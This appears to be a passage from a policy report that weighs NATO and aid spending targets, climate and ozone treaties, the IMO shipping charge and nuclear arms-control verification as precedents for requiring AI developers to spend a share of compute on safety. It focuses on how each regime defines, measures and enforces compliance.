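Spain obtained an exemption from the new 5% target, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), and ICDS reports that Spain restated its opposition in 2026. Spain had accepted the old 2% target, at least on paper, since its estimated defense spending rose from 0.92% of GDP in 2014 to exactly 2.00% in 2025. The exemption let the other members announce a common figure, but it also showed them that a government could refuse the new target and stay in the alliance.

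### What counts as defence

NATO counts as defence spending a national government's payments specifically for its own armed forces, those of its allies or the alliance as a whole. Pensions for retired soldiers count. Spending on police and coastguards counts only for the share of those forces that has military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad. If a project is partly civilian, such as an airfield, only the military part counts.

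Czechia has tested these limits by classing the completion of a motorway to the Polish border as defence spending, according to European Pravda's *Why Czechia wants to cut defence spending* (2026). Tanks could use the road, but so would many lorries, and the government would probably have finished it anyway. Czechia reported spending 2.01% of GDP on defence for 2025, but NATO recognised 1.85%, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). For 2026 it reported 2.06% and NATO recognised 1.78%.

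The practice began before the present government. Jana Černochová, the previous defence minister, complained that NATO had rejected every item from other ministries and had applied a new method retroactively. She also said in Respekt's *Naše vláda věřila, že dvouprocentní závazek na obranu splnila* (2026) that her government had followed its NATO ambassador, who believed it should include as many items from other ministries as possible. That ambassador is now responsible for the country's NATO commitments.

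The rejected items came to about 8% of what Czechia reported for 2025 and 14% for 2026. Both shares are below the 24% of research spending that Chinese manufacturers relabelled, and some of the Czech gap may reflect honest disagreement about the rules. NATO's rejection of the items is encouraging because it shows that a central body with an agreed definition can embarrass a member government. An AI agreement would need a body willing to do the same.

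NATO's broader 1.5% target is much easier to meet. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects 17 members to meet it in 2026, nine years before the deadline, compared with five for the core defence target. ICDS notes that NATO's official spending figures exclude this category, so outsiders can't easily check it. Because more than half the members are expected to meet the target the year after adopting it, they are probably counting a lot of spending they had already planned.

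A separate category at least keeps doubtful items out of the core figure. Reporting spending on customer filters and human feedback separately would do the same for an AI rule, as long as governments didn't announce a combined total like NATO's 5%.

The equipment target is a better model. CSIS finds that the average share of defence budgets going to equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, and ICDS expects every member except Norway to meet the 20% minimum in 2026. Countries that are rearming buy more equipment anyway, so the target doesn't explain the whole rise. But setting a minimum for one category within the overall spending target gives governments some say over what the money buys. An AI rule could reserve part of the required safety spending for neglected work, such as controlling models that a developer doesn't trust.

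### The target, the war and American pressure

The effect of the 2% target is hard to separate from the effects of Russia's war and American pressure. The 2014 target was a response to Russia, and American officials use the targets to decide whom to criticise. Defense News' *NATO says all allies to meet 2% defense spending target this year* (2025) attributes the recent rise in spending to both the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and criticism from President Donald Trump. The timing and location of the increases give some idea of how much each factor mattered.

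The target had a modest record in the eight years from the Wales summit to the invasion. CSIS calculates that European members and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation, or about 3.6% a year, and the number of members meeting the 2% target rose only from three to seven. Over the next three years, the group raised its spending by 54%, or more than 15% a year. Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2023 and 2024, account for about 13% of that increase in NATO's 2025 estimates. The rest is still far too large to credit to a target that had been in place since 2014.

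The increases also came at different times in different places, as these shares of GDP from NATO's 2025 estimates show.

| Country | 2014 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.86% | 2.19% | 3.27% | 4.48% |
| Lithuania | 0.88% | 1.95% | 2.71% | 4.00% |
| Estonia | 1.90% | 2.02% | 3.00% | 3.38% |
| Italy | 1.13% | 1.52% | 1.47% | 2.01% |
| Canada | 1.01% | 1.27% | 1.33% | 2.01% |
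| Belgium | 0.97% | 1.04% | 1.18% | 2.00% |
| Spain | 0.92% | 1.02% | 1.16% | 2.00% |

Poland, Lithuania and Estonia all border Russia. They raised their spending sharply after the invasion and went far past 2%, which a 2% target can't explain. Italy, Canada, Belgium and Spain changed little in the first two years of the war, then all jumped to almost exactly 2% in 2025, the year Trump returned to office and demanded more spending.

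The war probably explains most of the increase in the east. In the west, the target seems to have mattered mainly because it gave the United States a specific number to press for. The target alone had failed to bring those four countries to 2% for a decade, and the war alone didn't do so quickly either.

Czechia doesn't fit this account well, because it is much closer to the fighting than Spain and still fell short. The 2025 figures are also estimates based on plans, and increases of 35% to 57% in one year may partly reflect generous counting. But the division between countries near Russia and those further away may last. Nečas (2026), in *From Wales to The Hague*, forecasts spending by nine eastern members to 2035, with some heading towards 5.5% of GDP and those in Central Europe and the Balkans towards 3.5%.

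A NATO member that falls short mostly faces criticism. ABC News' *US envoy to NATO criticizes Czech Republic's 'disappointing' spending on defense* (2026) reports that the American ambassador to NATO called Czechia's progress "disappointing" at a conference in Prague in September 2026. The prime minister promised to reach 2% in 2027, while his finance minister called 5% "unrealistic". NATO's July data had put Czechia just above 2% for 2026, but The Straits Times' *US envoy raps Czech Republic for lagging on defence spending* (2026) reported that it would miss the target again. Czechia is one of ten members that NATO lists as having a national law or political agreement to spend at least 2%, so a domestic commitment didn't prevent the shortfall.

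In June 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went beyond criticism and said that American payment of "annual NATO dues" would depend on other members meeting their spending targets. If he meant NATO's common funds, the threat is small, because the American share of those was less than €700 million in 2025. In the same speech he announced a review of American forces and bases in Europe, which is a much more serious matter for governments that rely on American troops for protection.

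### The 0.7% aid target

The United Nations has asked rich countries since 1970 to give 0.7% of national income in aid. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that only four donors exceeded that share in 2025: Norway at 1.03%, Luxembourg at 0.99%, Sweden at 0.85% and Denmark at 0.72%. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, decides what counts as aid.

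The committee's members gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined income. Reaching 0.7% would have taken about $470 billion. Aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest fall on record, and 26 of the 34 donors cut their spending. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut theirs.

The donors' economies were still growing in 2025, so a fall in income doesn't explain the cuts. The OECD points to political and budget pressures. It projects that aid will fall a further 5.8% in 2026 and that in 2028 it will be 6.6% below its 2025 level. These projections may be optimistic, because aid fell more in 2025 than the OECD had forecast, according to its June policy brief, OECD (2026).

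Donors can also count some of the cost of supporting refugees within their own borders as aid. In 2025 they counted $23.0 billion this way, or 13.2% of all aid. Without that spending, their combined share would have been about 0.23% of national income.

Refugee costs should arguably count as aid, since sheltering people who have fled a war is humanitarian help wherever it happens. But the money stays in the donor's economy and does little for development in poor countries. The government would also have to house many of these refugees even without an aid target.

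Refugee costs also make total aid a poor guide to what governments have decided. These costs peaked in 2022, when people fled Ukraine, and have since fallen by 36.8%. Czechia's aid fell by 28% in 2025, largely because it spent less on refugees, while Spain's rose by 10.7%, partly because its refugee costs rose. Governments also cut other aid in 2025. Direct aid for development projects and technical help, which excludes refugee costs, emergency relief and debt relief, fell by 26.3%.

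The rules on loans have an even larger effect on some countries. Suppose a donor lends $100 million on such easy terms that the repayments are worth only $60 million today. Under the old method, the donor counted $100 million when it made the loan and subtracted repayments of the principal as they arrived. Since the 2018 figures, donors have counted only the gift portion of the loan, here $40 million, in the headline total.

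The new method is more sensible because it measures what the donor gives up. It raised total reported aid by only 1.6% in 2025, but it raised Japan's by 19.9% and lowered Canada's by 28.5%. The donors agreed on the change among themselves. If AI developers or their governments similarly controlled the definition of safety spending, each would have a reason to argue for the version that suited its own accounts.

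### Why defence did better than aid

The two targets are similar in how members define and report the spending. They differ more in what happens after a shortfall and in who benefits.

| Question | Defence | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the spending? | NATO members, by agreement | A committee of donors |
| Who publishes the figures? | NATO, which can reject items that governments report | The OECD, from donors' reports |
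| What happens after a shortfall? | Criticism, and American threats over money and bases | Criticism and appeals |
| Does a member gain from its own spending? | Yes, through its own security | Mostly indirectly |

Better definitions or statistics don't explain the difference in results. The OECD publishes detailed figures every year, and the worst fall in aid on record happened anyway. In a press release on the cuts, the OECD (2026) pleaded with donors to reverse them, but it could do little more.

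The most likely explanation is that a country's defence budget protects the country itself. Aid also follows self-interest to some extent. Most donors cut their total aid in 2025, but 23 increased their direct aid to Ukraine. Counting money from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries. Self-interest isn't the only reason, since more than $20 billion of Ukraine's total came through a single loan scheme and its needs were enormous. But a war in Europe affects European donors much more directly than poverty in Africa does.

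Even when a government has its own interest in spending, it may free ride, relying on other countries to spend instead. Belgium and Spain spent little more than 1% of GDP on defence for years, while the United States spent over 3% and protected them anyway. AI safety spending probably falls somewhere between defence and aid. A government gains if its own developers are less likely to cause a disaster at home, but other countries share much of that benefit.

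The American record shows the risk of an agreement that depends on one large member. In 2025 the United States pressed its allies to raise their defence spending while cutting its own foreign aid by more than half. China belongs to neither NATO nor the donors' committee, so their targets provide no evidence of whether it would keep a spending promise to the United States.

Members want credit for spending under both targets, so they have a reason to overreport it, whereas a government that had agreed to cut its military budget would have a reason to hide spending. An AI safety floor would also encourage overreporting. This would make checking easier, because other governments could refuse to count anything the spender failed to document, much as NATO refused to count the Czech items.

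### Binding treasuries and binding companies

NATO and aid targets apply to governments' own budgets, whereas an AI rule would apply to companies. A government can spend 2% of GDP on defence if its parliament approves the money and its ministries spend it. It would need to do more to make AI developers devote 25% of their compute to safety: pass a law, appoint a regulator, define what counts as safety work, audit the companies and punish those that cheated.

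The promise could fail at any of these steps, and other governments might not notice. Two countries could both report 25% when one audited its developers strictly and the other let them count customer filters and bug fixes as safety spending. NATO could examine the Czech motorway because it appeared in a national budget, but an AI developer's spending would appear only in private records.

Binding companies is in some ways easier than holding governments to an aid target. Aid competes with hospitals and pensions for public money, and finance ministers can cut it in a single budget. Developers would pay for their own safety work, so a government in financial trouble would save nothing by cancelling the requirement. It might still weaken the rule if its developers complained that they were losing to foreign rivals.

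A government can also fine a company that breaks the law, which nobody can do to a treasury that misses a NATO target. Enforcement within each country could therefore be much stronger than it is in NATO or the aid system. State laboratories would be an exception, because the government would be enforcing the rule against itself. Enforcement between countries would be no stronger unless the agreement added penalties, which the NATO and aid targets lack.

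Governments would also have to decide whether to promise a national average or a minimum for every developer. NATO members and aid donors don't have this problem, since each country reports one total. If a country had two AI developers of equal size, and one used 45% of its compute for safety while the other used 5%, the national average would be 25%. The danger would come mainly from the second developer, so the promise would have to apply to each company, and other governments would need to see each company's figures.

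## Climate and ozone treaties

To protect the atmosphere, governments have tried stronger measures than the NATO and aid targets. They have agreed to binding limits with penalties, restricted trade with countries outside a treaty and paid poorer countries to comply. They have also drafted, but not adopted, a worldwide charge on shipping companies.

| Agreement | What it requires | How governments measure it | Who pays | What follows a breach |
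|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | A fixed limit on each rich country's emissions | National emission accounts, with expert review | The country that must cut or buy credits | A tighter limit in the next period |
| Paris Agreement | A target that each government chooses | National reports, with expert review | Each country | Expert comments and criticism |
| Climate finance goals | A yearly sum for poorer countries | Donors' own reports | Mostly rich governments | Criticism |
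| Montreal Protocol | An end to making and using listed chemicals | Production and trade reports, and air samples | Producers and users, with a fund for poorer countries | Help first, then possible loss of treaty rights, including trade |
| Shipping framework (draft) | A limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy | Ships' reports and certificates | Ship operators | A charge per tonne |

Only the climate finance goals require spending, so they are the closest match to a spending-share rule. The others limit something physical.

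### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. China had no limit because the treaty classed it as a developing country. The United States negotiated a 7% cut but never ratified the treaty. The Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that set no commitments for developing countries. Kyoto therefore never limited emissions from the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI.

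The penalty was strict on paper. If a country had a limit of 100 units and emitted 120, its limit for the next period would fall by 26 units, which is the 20 excess units plus 30% of that excess. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limit and would lose the right to sell emission permits.

The flaw was that governments had not yet negotiated the next period's limits, so a country facing the penalty could bargain for a looser limit, refuse a new one or leave. Canada had promised a 6% cut from 1990 levels, but by the late 2000s its emissions were more than 15% above 1990 levels. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, saying that staying would mean buying about C$14 billion in credits. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused limits for the second period, and the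 amendment setting those limits came into force only on the day that period ended.

The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto Protocol limits met them, some by buying credits. This record is less impressive because emissions in Russia and its neighbours had collapsed with their economies in the early 1990s. Their limits were set relative to 1990 emissions, so these countries had spare permits without doing anything to cut emissions. A rule that required AI developers to raise safety spending above some past year's level would give a similar advantage to any developer that had spent little that year.

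Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. This penalty would work better on companies than on countries. A developer that fell 10 million chip-hours short of the minimum it must spend on safety could owe an extra 13 million the following year, and it couldn't escape the debt by withdrawing from its own country's law. A government that found the rule too expensive could still withdraw from the treaty, as Canada withdrew from Kyoto.

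### Targets that governments choose themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with targets that each government chooses for itself. Governments renew their targets every five years and report on progress every two. Experts review the reports, but the compliance committee can't punish anyone. Under a similar AI agreement, the United States might promise that its developers would use 10% of their compute for safety while China promised 5%, and each government would publish what its developers had done.

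This design attracts members. By November 2026, 167 of the nearly 200 parties had submitted new climate plans, 140 had filed their first progress reports under the current system, and experts had reviewed 112 of those reports, according to a draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) found that most governments had missed the expected date for new plans and that their plans together fell short of the agreement's goals.

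It is hard to tell how much difference the agreement has made. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, UN climate chief Stiell (2026) writes that the world was heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN cooperation and is now heading for about 2.6°C if governments keep all their current pledges. But he notes that more than 90% of new renewable power projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. Governments would have built a lot of solar power without a treaty because it is cheap, although the treaty may have helped to lower its price. AI developers have no comparable reason to do safety research, because most of it doesn't save them money.

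The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined three months later and withdrew again in January 2026, the month President Trump ordered it out of the parent climate convention. According to C2ES, an American climate think tank, it sent no delegation to the 2025 summit, its first absence since governments adopted that convention in 1992. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the United States also dropped commitments it had made to climate funds, leaving large gaps.

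The 167 new plans suggest the agreement can survive without the United States, which produces a minority of the world's emissions. An AI agreement would probably need the United States to survive, because so many of the leading developers are American.

Decisions by consensus are another weakness. At the November 2026 summit in Antalya, governments settled several technical matters but not the main political text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for an advocacy network that sides with developing countries, and European negotiators would no doubt dispute their account. Either way, a few determined governments could block a decision. If every member of an AI agreement had to approve a higher rate or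 a new list of qualifying work, the rule could soon be out of date.

### Two counts of the same climate money

In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year above the goal. The charity Oxfam estimated the true value of the 2022 money at $28 billion to $35 billion.

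The OECD and Oxfam both used donors' reports but counted the money differently. The OECD included loans at full value, along with private investment that public money had helped to attract. Oxfam left out the private investment, counted only the gift portion of each loan, and counted only part of the money for projects in which climate was one of several aims. The treatment of loans matters because they made up more than two thirds of public climate finance.

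Suppose a donor lends a country $100 million for a road, with a gift portion of $40 million, and flood drainage makes up 30% of the project.

| Way of counting | Climate finance |
|---|---|
| The whole loan | $100 million |
| The gift portion only | $40 million |
| The gift portion of the drainage only | $12 million |

Reporting the loan as $100 million is defensible, since the borrower gets that much to build with. But the OECD's headline aid total would include only $40 million of it. Governments never agreed on one method for counting climate finance, so they can't settle whether rich countries kept their promise.

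In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Some of the increase comes from a wider definition, which now lets governments count all the climate lending of international development banks, including the share that belongs to the banks' poorer member countries.

Reported figures for AI safety spending could differ just as widely. A safety team's chip-hours might come to $400 million at the market price, $200 million at cost, and $60 million at cost if only 30% of the work was really about safety. The developer might also give outside researchers free access to its models and count their salaries as money it had attracted. Governments would need to agree on how to count such items before announcing a percentage, because they would have little reason to adopt a stricter method after reporting success under a generous one.

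### How the ozone treaty ended most production

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of these agreements. It requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings.

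The treaty gave poorer countries more time to phase out HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs. Richer countries finished in 2020, while developing countries have until 2030, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. In 2016 members extended the treaty to HFCs, a later replacement that does not damage the ozone layer but warms the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Members can also tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. A similar power would be useful in an AI agreement if the required share of revenue had to rise as models became more capable.

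The Montreal Protocol put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage in trade. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, so each country that joined left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Joining also gave poorer countries access to the Multilateral Fund, which richer members finance. The fund pays the extra cost when a factory in a poorer country switches to a safer chemical.

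The fund is now short of money. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, or 41–57% of that. Only $360 million was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier years. The previous three-year total was $965 million.

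Even so, these are small sums for a treaty that changed a worldwide industry. The fund could achieve a lot because it paid only for the switch, and factories that had switched had little reason to go back. Safety research is a continuing cost, so a similar fund for AI would have to pay every year. It would also do little to persuade the United States or China, neither of which needs the money.

### The illegal CFC-11

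Members of the Montreal Protocol had reported ending nearly all CFC production by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, announced that someone seemed to be making CFC-11 again. Emissions in 2014–2016 were 25%, or more than 13,000 tonnes a year, above the 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

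Without entering a factory, the scientists found more CFC-11 in the air than leaks from old foam and refrigerators could explain. Measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan then traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China's government responded by cracking down on production, according to *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* (Inside Climate News). World CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (26%) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before 2012 (NOAA, 2021). In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate that up to 112,000 extra tonnes remained in the region, probably in new products such as foam, and will leak out over time. They still conclude that the world avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's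 recovery, perhaps because of the quick reporting and the Chinese response.

This is useful evidence about China. Its government acted against its own companies after foreign scientists exposed a breach, and no other country had to impose a penalty. But the companies made a cheap chemical for foam, so the government lost little by closing them down. It would have much more to lose by punishing a leading AI developer.

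The timing is less encouraging for AI. Emissions began to rise around 2012 or 2013, scientists announced the rise in 2018, and emissions fell sharply in 2019. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes over decades. The dangerous period in Gan's model of AI development lasts 18 months, so it would end before anyone discovered a breach that took five years to find.

Good measurements don't settle every case either. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can explain. In response, members asked for more analysis in November 2026 and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but they failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

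The treaty's definitions also contain a loophole that lets factories make CFCs if they use them up entirely as raw material for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing unreported production of this kind, some of it as a by-product. So producers and regulators have to argue about a substance's purpose even when its chemical formula is exact. AI safety work is defined mostly by its purpose, so a spending requirement would invite the same argument.

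### Which of the ozone treaty's advantages AI shares

A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, so governments had few producers to persuade. The largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. DuPont and its rivals could accept a ban because it created a market for the replacements they expected to sell. The replacements also kept refrigerators cold, so customers did not have to give them up.

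Governments also had strong reasons of their own to act. A thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer everywhere, and American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if other countries did nothing. The theory of why governments join agreements covers how far such reasons can hold an AI agreement together.

| Advantage | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
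| Few producers | Yes, at present |
| Substitutes that producers can sell | No |
| A strong national interest in acting alone | Partly, since a government gains if its own developers cause fewer accidents |
| Goods that outsiders need and members can withhold | Perhaps, for advanced chips |
| Evidence of cheating that crosses borders | No, apart from published research |

The lack of substitutes is the biggest problem. A developer can't replace a powerful model with an equally useful one that is known to be safe, because nobody knows how to build one. Safety research might eventually produce one, so a spending-share rule would fund a search for substitutes like the one chemical companies had largely finished by the time governments banned CFCs.

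The number of AI developers may not stay small. The illegal CFC-11 came from producers that were easy to overlook, long after the big chemical companies had stopped making it. If training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough, an agreement that covers only the largest developers will similarly miss others that can train one.

### A charge on ships worldwide

The shipping plan is the closest governments have come to charging private companies worldwide. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft of its Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. The framework would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to the IMO (2025).

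Each ship would have to keep its emissions per unit of fuel energy below two limits, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten over time. A ship that missed only the stricter limit would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions above it. Emissions above the looser limit would cost $380 a tonne. The operator would pay by buying "remedial units" from a new international fund, or could use spare units from cleaner ships.

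A hypothetical ship uses 400 million megajoules of fuel energy a year and emits 95 grams per megajoule, and the limits are 80 and 90 grams. The 10 grams between the two limits amount to 4,000 tonnes and cost $400,000. The 5 grams above the looser limit amount to 2,000 tonnes and cost $760,000. The operator would owe $1.16 million in total, which it could reduce by burning cleaner fuel.

An AI rule could put a price on shortfalls in the same way. If p is the price of a missing chip-hour, r the required share, R the developer's total chip-hours and S its safety chip-hours, a developer below the floor would pay

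p × (r × R − S)

A developer that ran 1 billion chip-hours and used 15% of them for safety instead of the required 25% would be 100 million chip-hours short. At $4 per chip-hour, it would pay $400 million. This payment resembles the rebates that American health insurers owe, except that the money would go to a common fund.

The effect of a charge depends heavily on its size. Williams and Sutton (2025), in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization’s Net-Zero Framework*, expect paying the charge to be the cheapest choice for most conventional ships until at least 2031, with payments totaling $11–13 billion a year. AI developers would likewise pay rather than do the safety research if an extra hour of capability research was worth more to them than $4. The payments would still be useful if the fund spent them well on safety, but they wouldn't slow capability research much.

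The enforcement plan relies on ships having to come into port. The country where a ship is registered would be responsible for it, and any port it visited could check its certificate for the whole year, according to the IMO. Williams and Sutton think this would make compliance a practical requirement for most world trade, although some operators could send their dirtiest ships between countries outside the scheme. They also warn that operators would report their own emissions and that some ports check less strictly than others. A company can sell access to an AI model without sending anything through a port, so governments would need some other point of control.

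### How the United States delayed the charge

In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the framework and 16 voted against it. China voted for it, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Final adoption needs two thirds of the yes and no votes, so the April result would have been enough.

On 10 October, a week before the planned vote on adoption, the United States threatened to retaliate against any country that supported the framework. It was considering barring ships from American ports, restricting visas, charging fees and sanctioning officials, Shakil reported for Reuters. At the meeting, Saudi Arabia called a vote on postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, and China, Russia and the big oil exporters voted for the delay, Lloyd's List reported. Japan, South Korea, Greece and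 Cyprus abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*.

The threats probably changed some votes, since several governments that had backed the plan in April backed away from it within days of hearing them. But they don't explain the whole result, because the oil exporters had opposed the plan from the start. Voting for more time also didn't necessarily mean opposing the plan. By late 2026 China was again among the framework's supporters, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

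The extra year didn't produce an agreement. In September 2026, the framework came through another round of talks largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). By the end of November, several delegations were arguing that the treaty the IMO wanted to amend didn't allow compulsory contributions (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). The United States again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

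On 4 December 2026 the meeting ended without a vote on adoption. The IMO's secretary general argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make later work on rules and checks harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments instead agreed on a three-page outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. The World Resources Institute says in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that most countries had backed the framework's basic design, and it blames a handful for blocking it.

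One option in the outline closely resembles a spending-share rule. Instead of paying the fund, a shipping company could invest in projects that cut shipping emissions. Carbon Brief traces the idea to a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. It points out that a company could earn a return on the investment, so missing its emissions target might be profitable. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work" and predicted that most of the money would go to "bankable projects", leaving small island states until last.

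AI developers that chose their own safety projects would face the same temptation. But letting companies keep the money answers the complaint about a global tax, which has been the most effective argument against the shipping charge. Negotiators of an AI rule may well have to accept some version of this trade-off. They could reduce the harm by requiring companies to pay a small part of the money, perhaps a tenth, into a common fund for audits and neglected research.

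For an AI agreement, the American tactics are more worrying than the delay. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, other countries could carry on without it, but in the shipping talks it stayed involved and threatened to punish governments that went ahead. Countries that tried to impose a minimum level of safety spending on American AI developers without American consent should expect similar threats.

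### Why a tonne of carbon is easier to regulate

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a ship or a power station. A regulator can therefore count tonnes without asking why a company emitted them, and a cheap cut does as much good as an expensive one of the same size. This is why Kyoto's members could trade permits and ships could trade spare units.

Safety chip-hours aren't interchangeable in this way. One developer might use 10 million chip-hours on an experiment that reveals a serious flaw, while another uses the same amount repeating work that everyone already trusts. If the two could trade, the developer with the less useful research would have cheaper hours to sell, and buyers would have no reason to care how useful the research was.

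A shipping company that finds a cheap clean fuel also pays less under the framework, whereas an AI developer that makes its safety work cheaper must still spend its full 25%.

The effect of a tighter rule is also much harder to predict for AI. Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that the European Union's carbon market handed out too many permits at first, and that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. Regulators could see that the limit was too loose and tighten it. In Gan's model, extra safety compute removes only about a third as much hazard if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and regulators would have no instrument for measuring that productivity.

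Christoph proposes using compute as AI's equivalent of the tonne, since cloud companies already meter it, but concedes that "compute is not harm". Developers would need permits for large training runs, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. This would reward results instead of spending, but it would require better tests for dangerous abilities than anyone has today.

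A limit on the compute used for large training runs would be closer to the ozone treaty than a safety spending requirement would, because it would restrict the activity that creates the danger. Inspectors also wouldn't have to judge whether a piece of research was about safety.

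## Nuclear arms control and limits on military budgets

Governments have been negotiating limits on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and the limits that lasted mostly applied to things another country could count, such as missile silos and warheads. Governments also tried to limit military spending, at the League of Nations in the 1930s and at the United Nations in the 1970s. These spending talks are the closest precedent for rival governments trying to agree on how to spend their money. They produced some careful accounting but never required any government to change its budget.

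### Counting launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. In 1972 they froze the number of their land-based launchers for long-range missiles, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, and capped the number on submarines. A launcher is the silo or tube that fires a missile. Silos are hard to hide, so each side counted the other's by satellite, and both promised not to conceal them.

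The 1972 agreement didn't limit warheads. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three each. This added 1,100 warheads but no launchers, and the Soviet Union soon did the same on a larger scale. Later agreements covered more and required more inspection.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits on each side | How the other side checked |
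|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Existing land-based launchers, capped submarine launchers | Satellites |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and signals from missile tests |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |

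Counting warheads required some simplification. SALT II set a stricter limit on launchers for missiles with several warheads, and if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit. Under New START, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although some could carry 16 or more. Both governments knew this was inaccurate but accepted it because the rule was the same for both and didn't require anyone to look inside a bomber.

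New START also shows how inspectors can check a number without learning much else. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with an identifying number for each, and notified each other when one moved. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, officers told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The crew could cover the warheads before opening the missile, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were built.

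Suppose a base has 50 missiles and five of them carry more warheads than declared. Inspectors who check one missile at random have a 10% chance of finding an overloaded one, and over ten such visits the chance rises to 65%. A government that cheated enough to matter would probably get caught.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's secretary of state called instead for a new era of arms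 control that included China.

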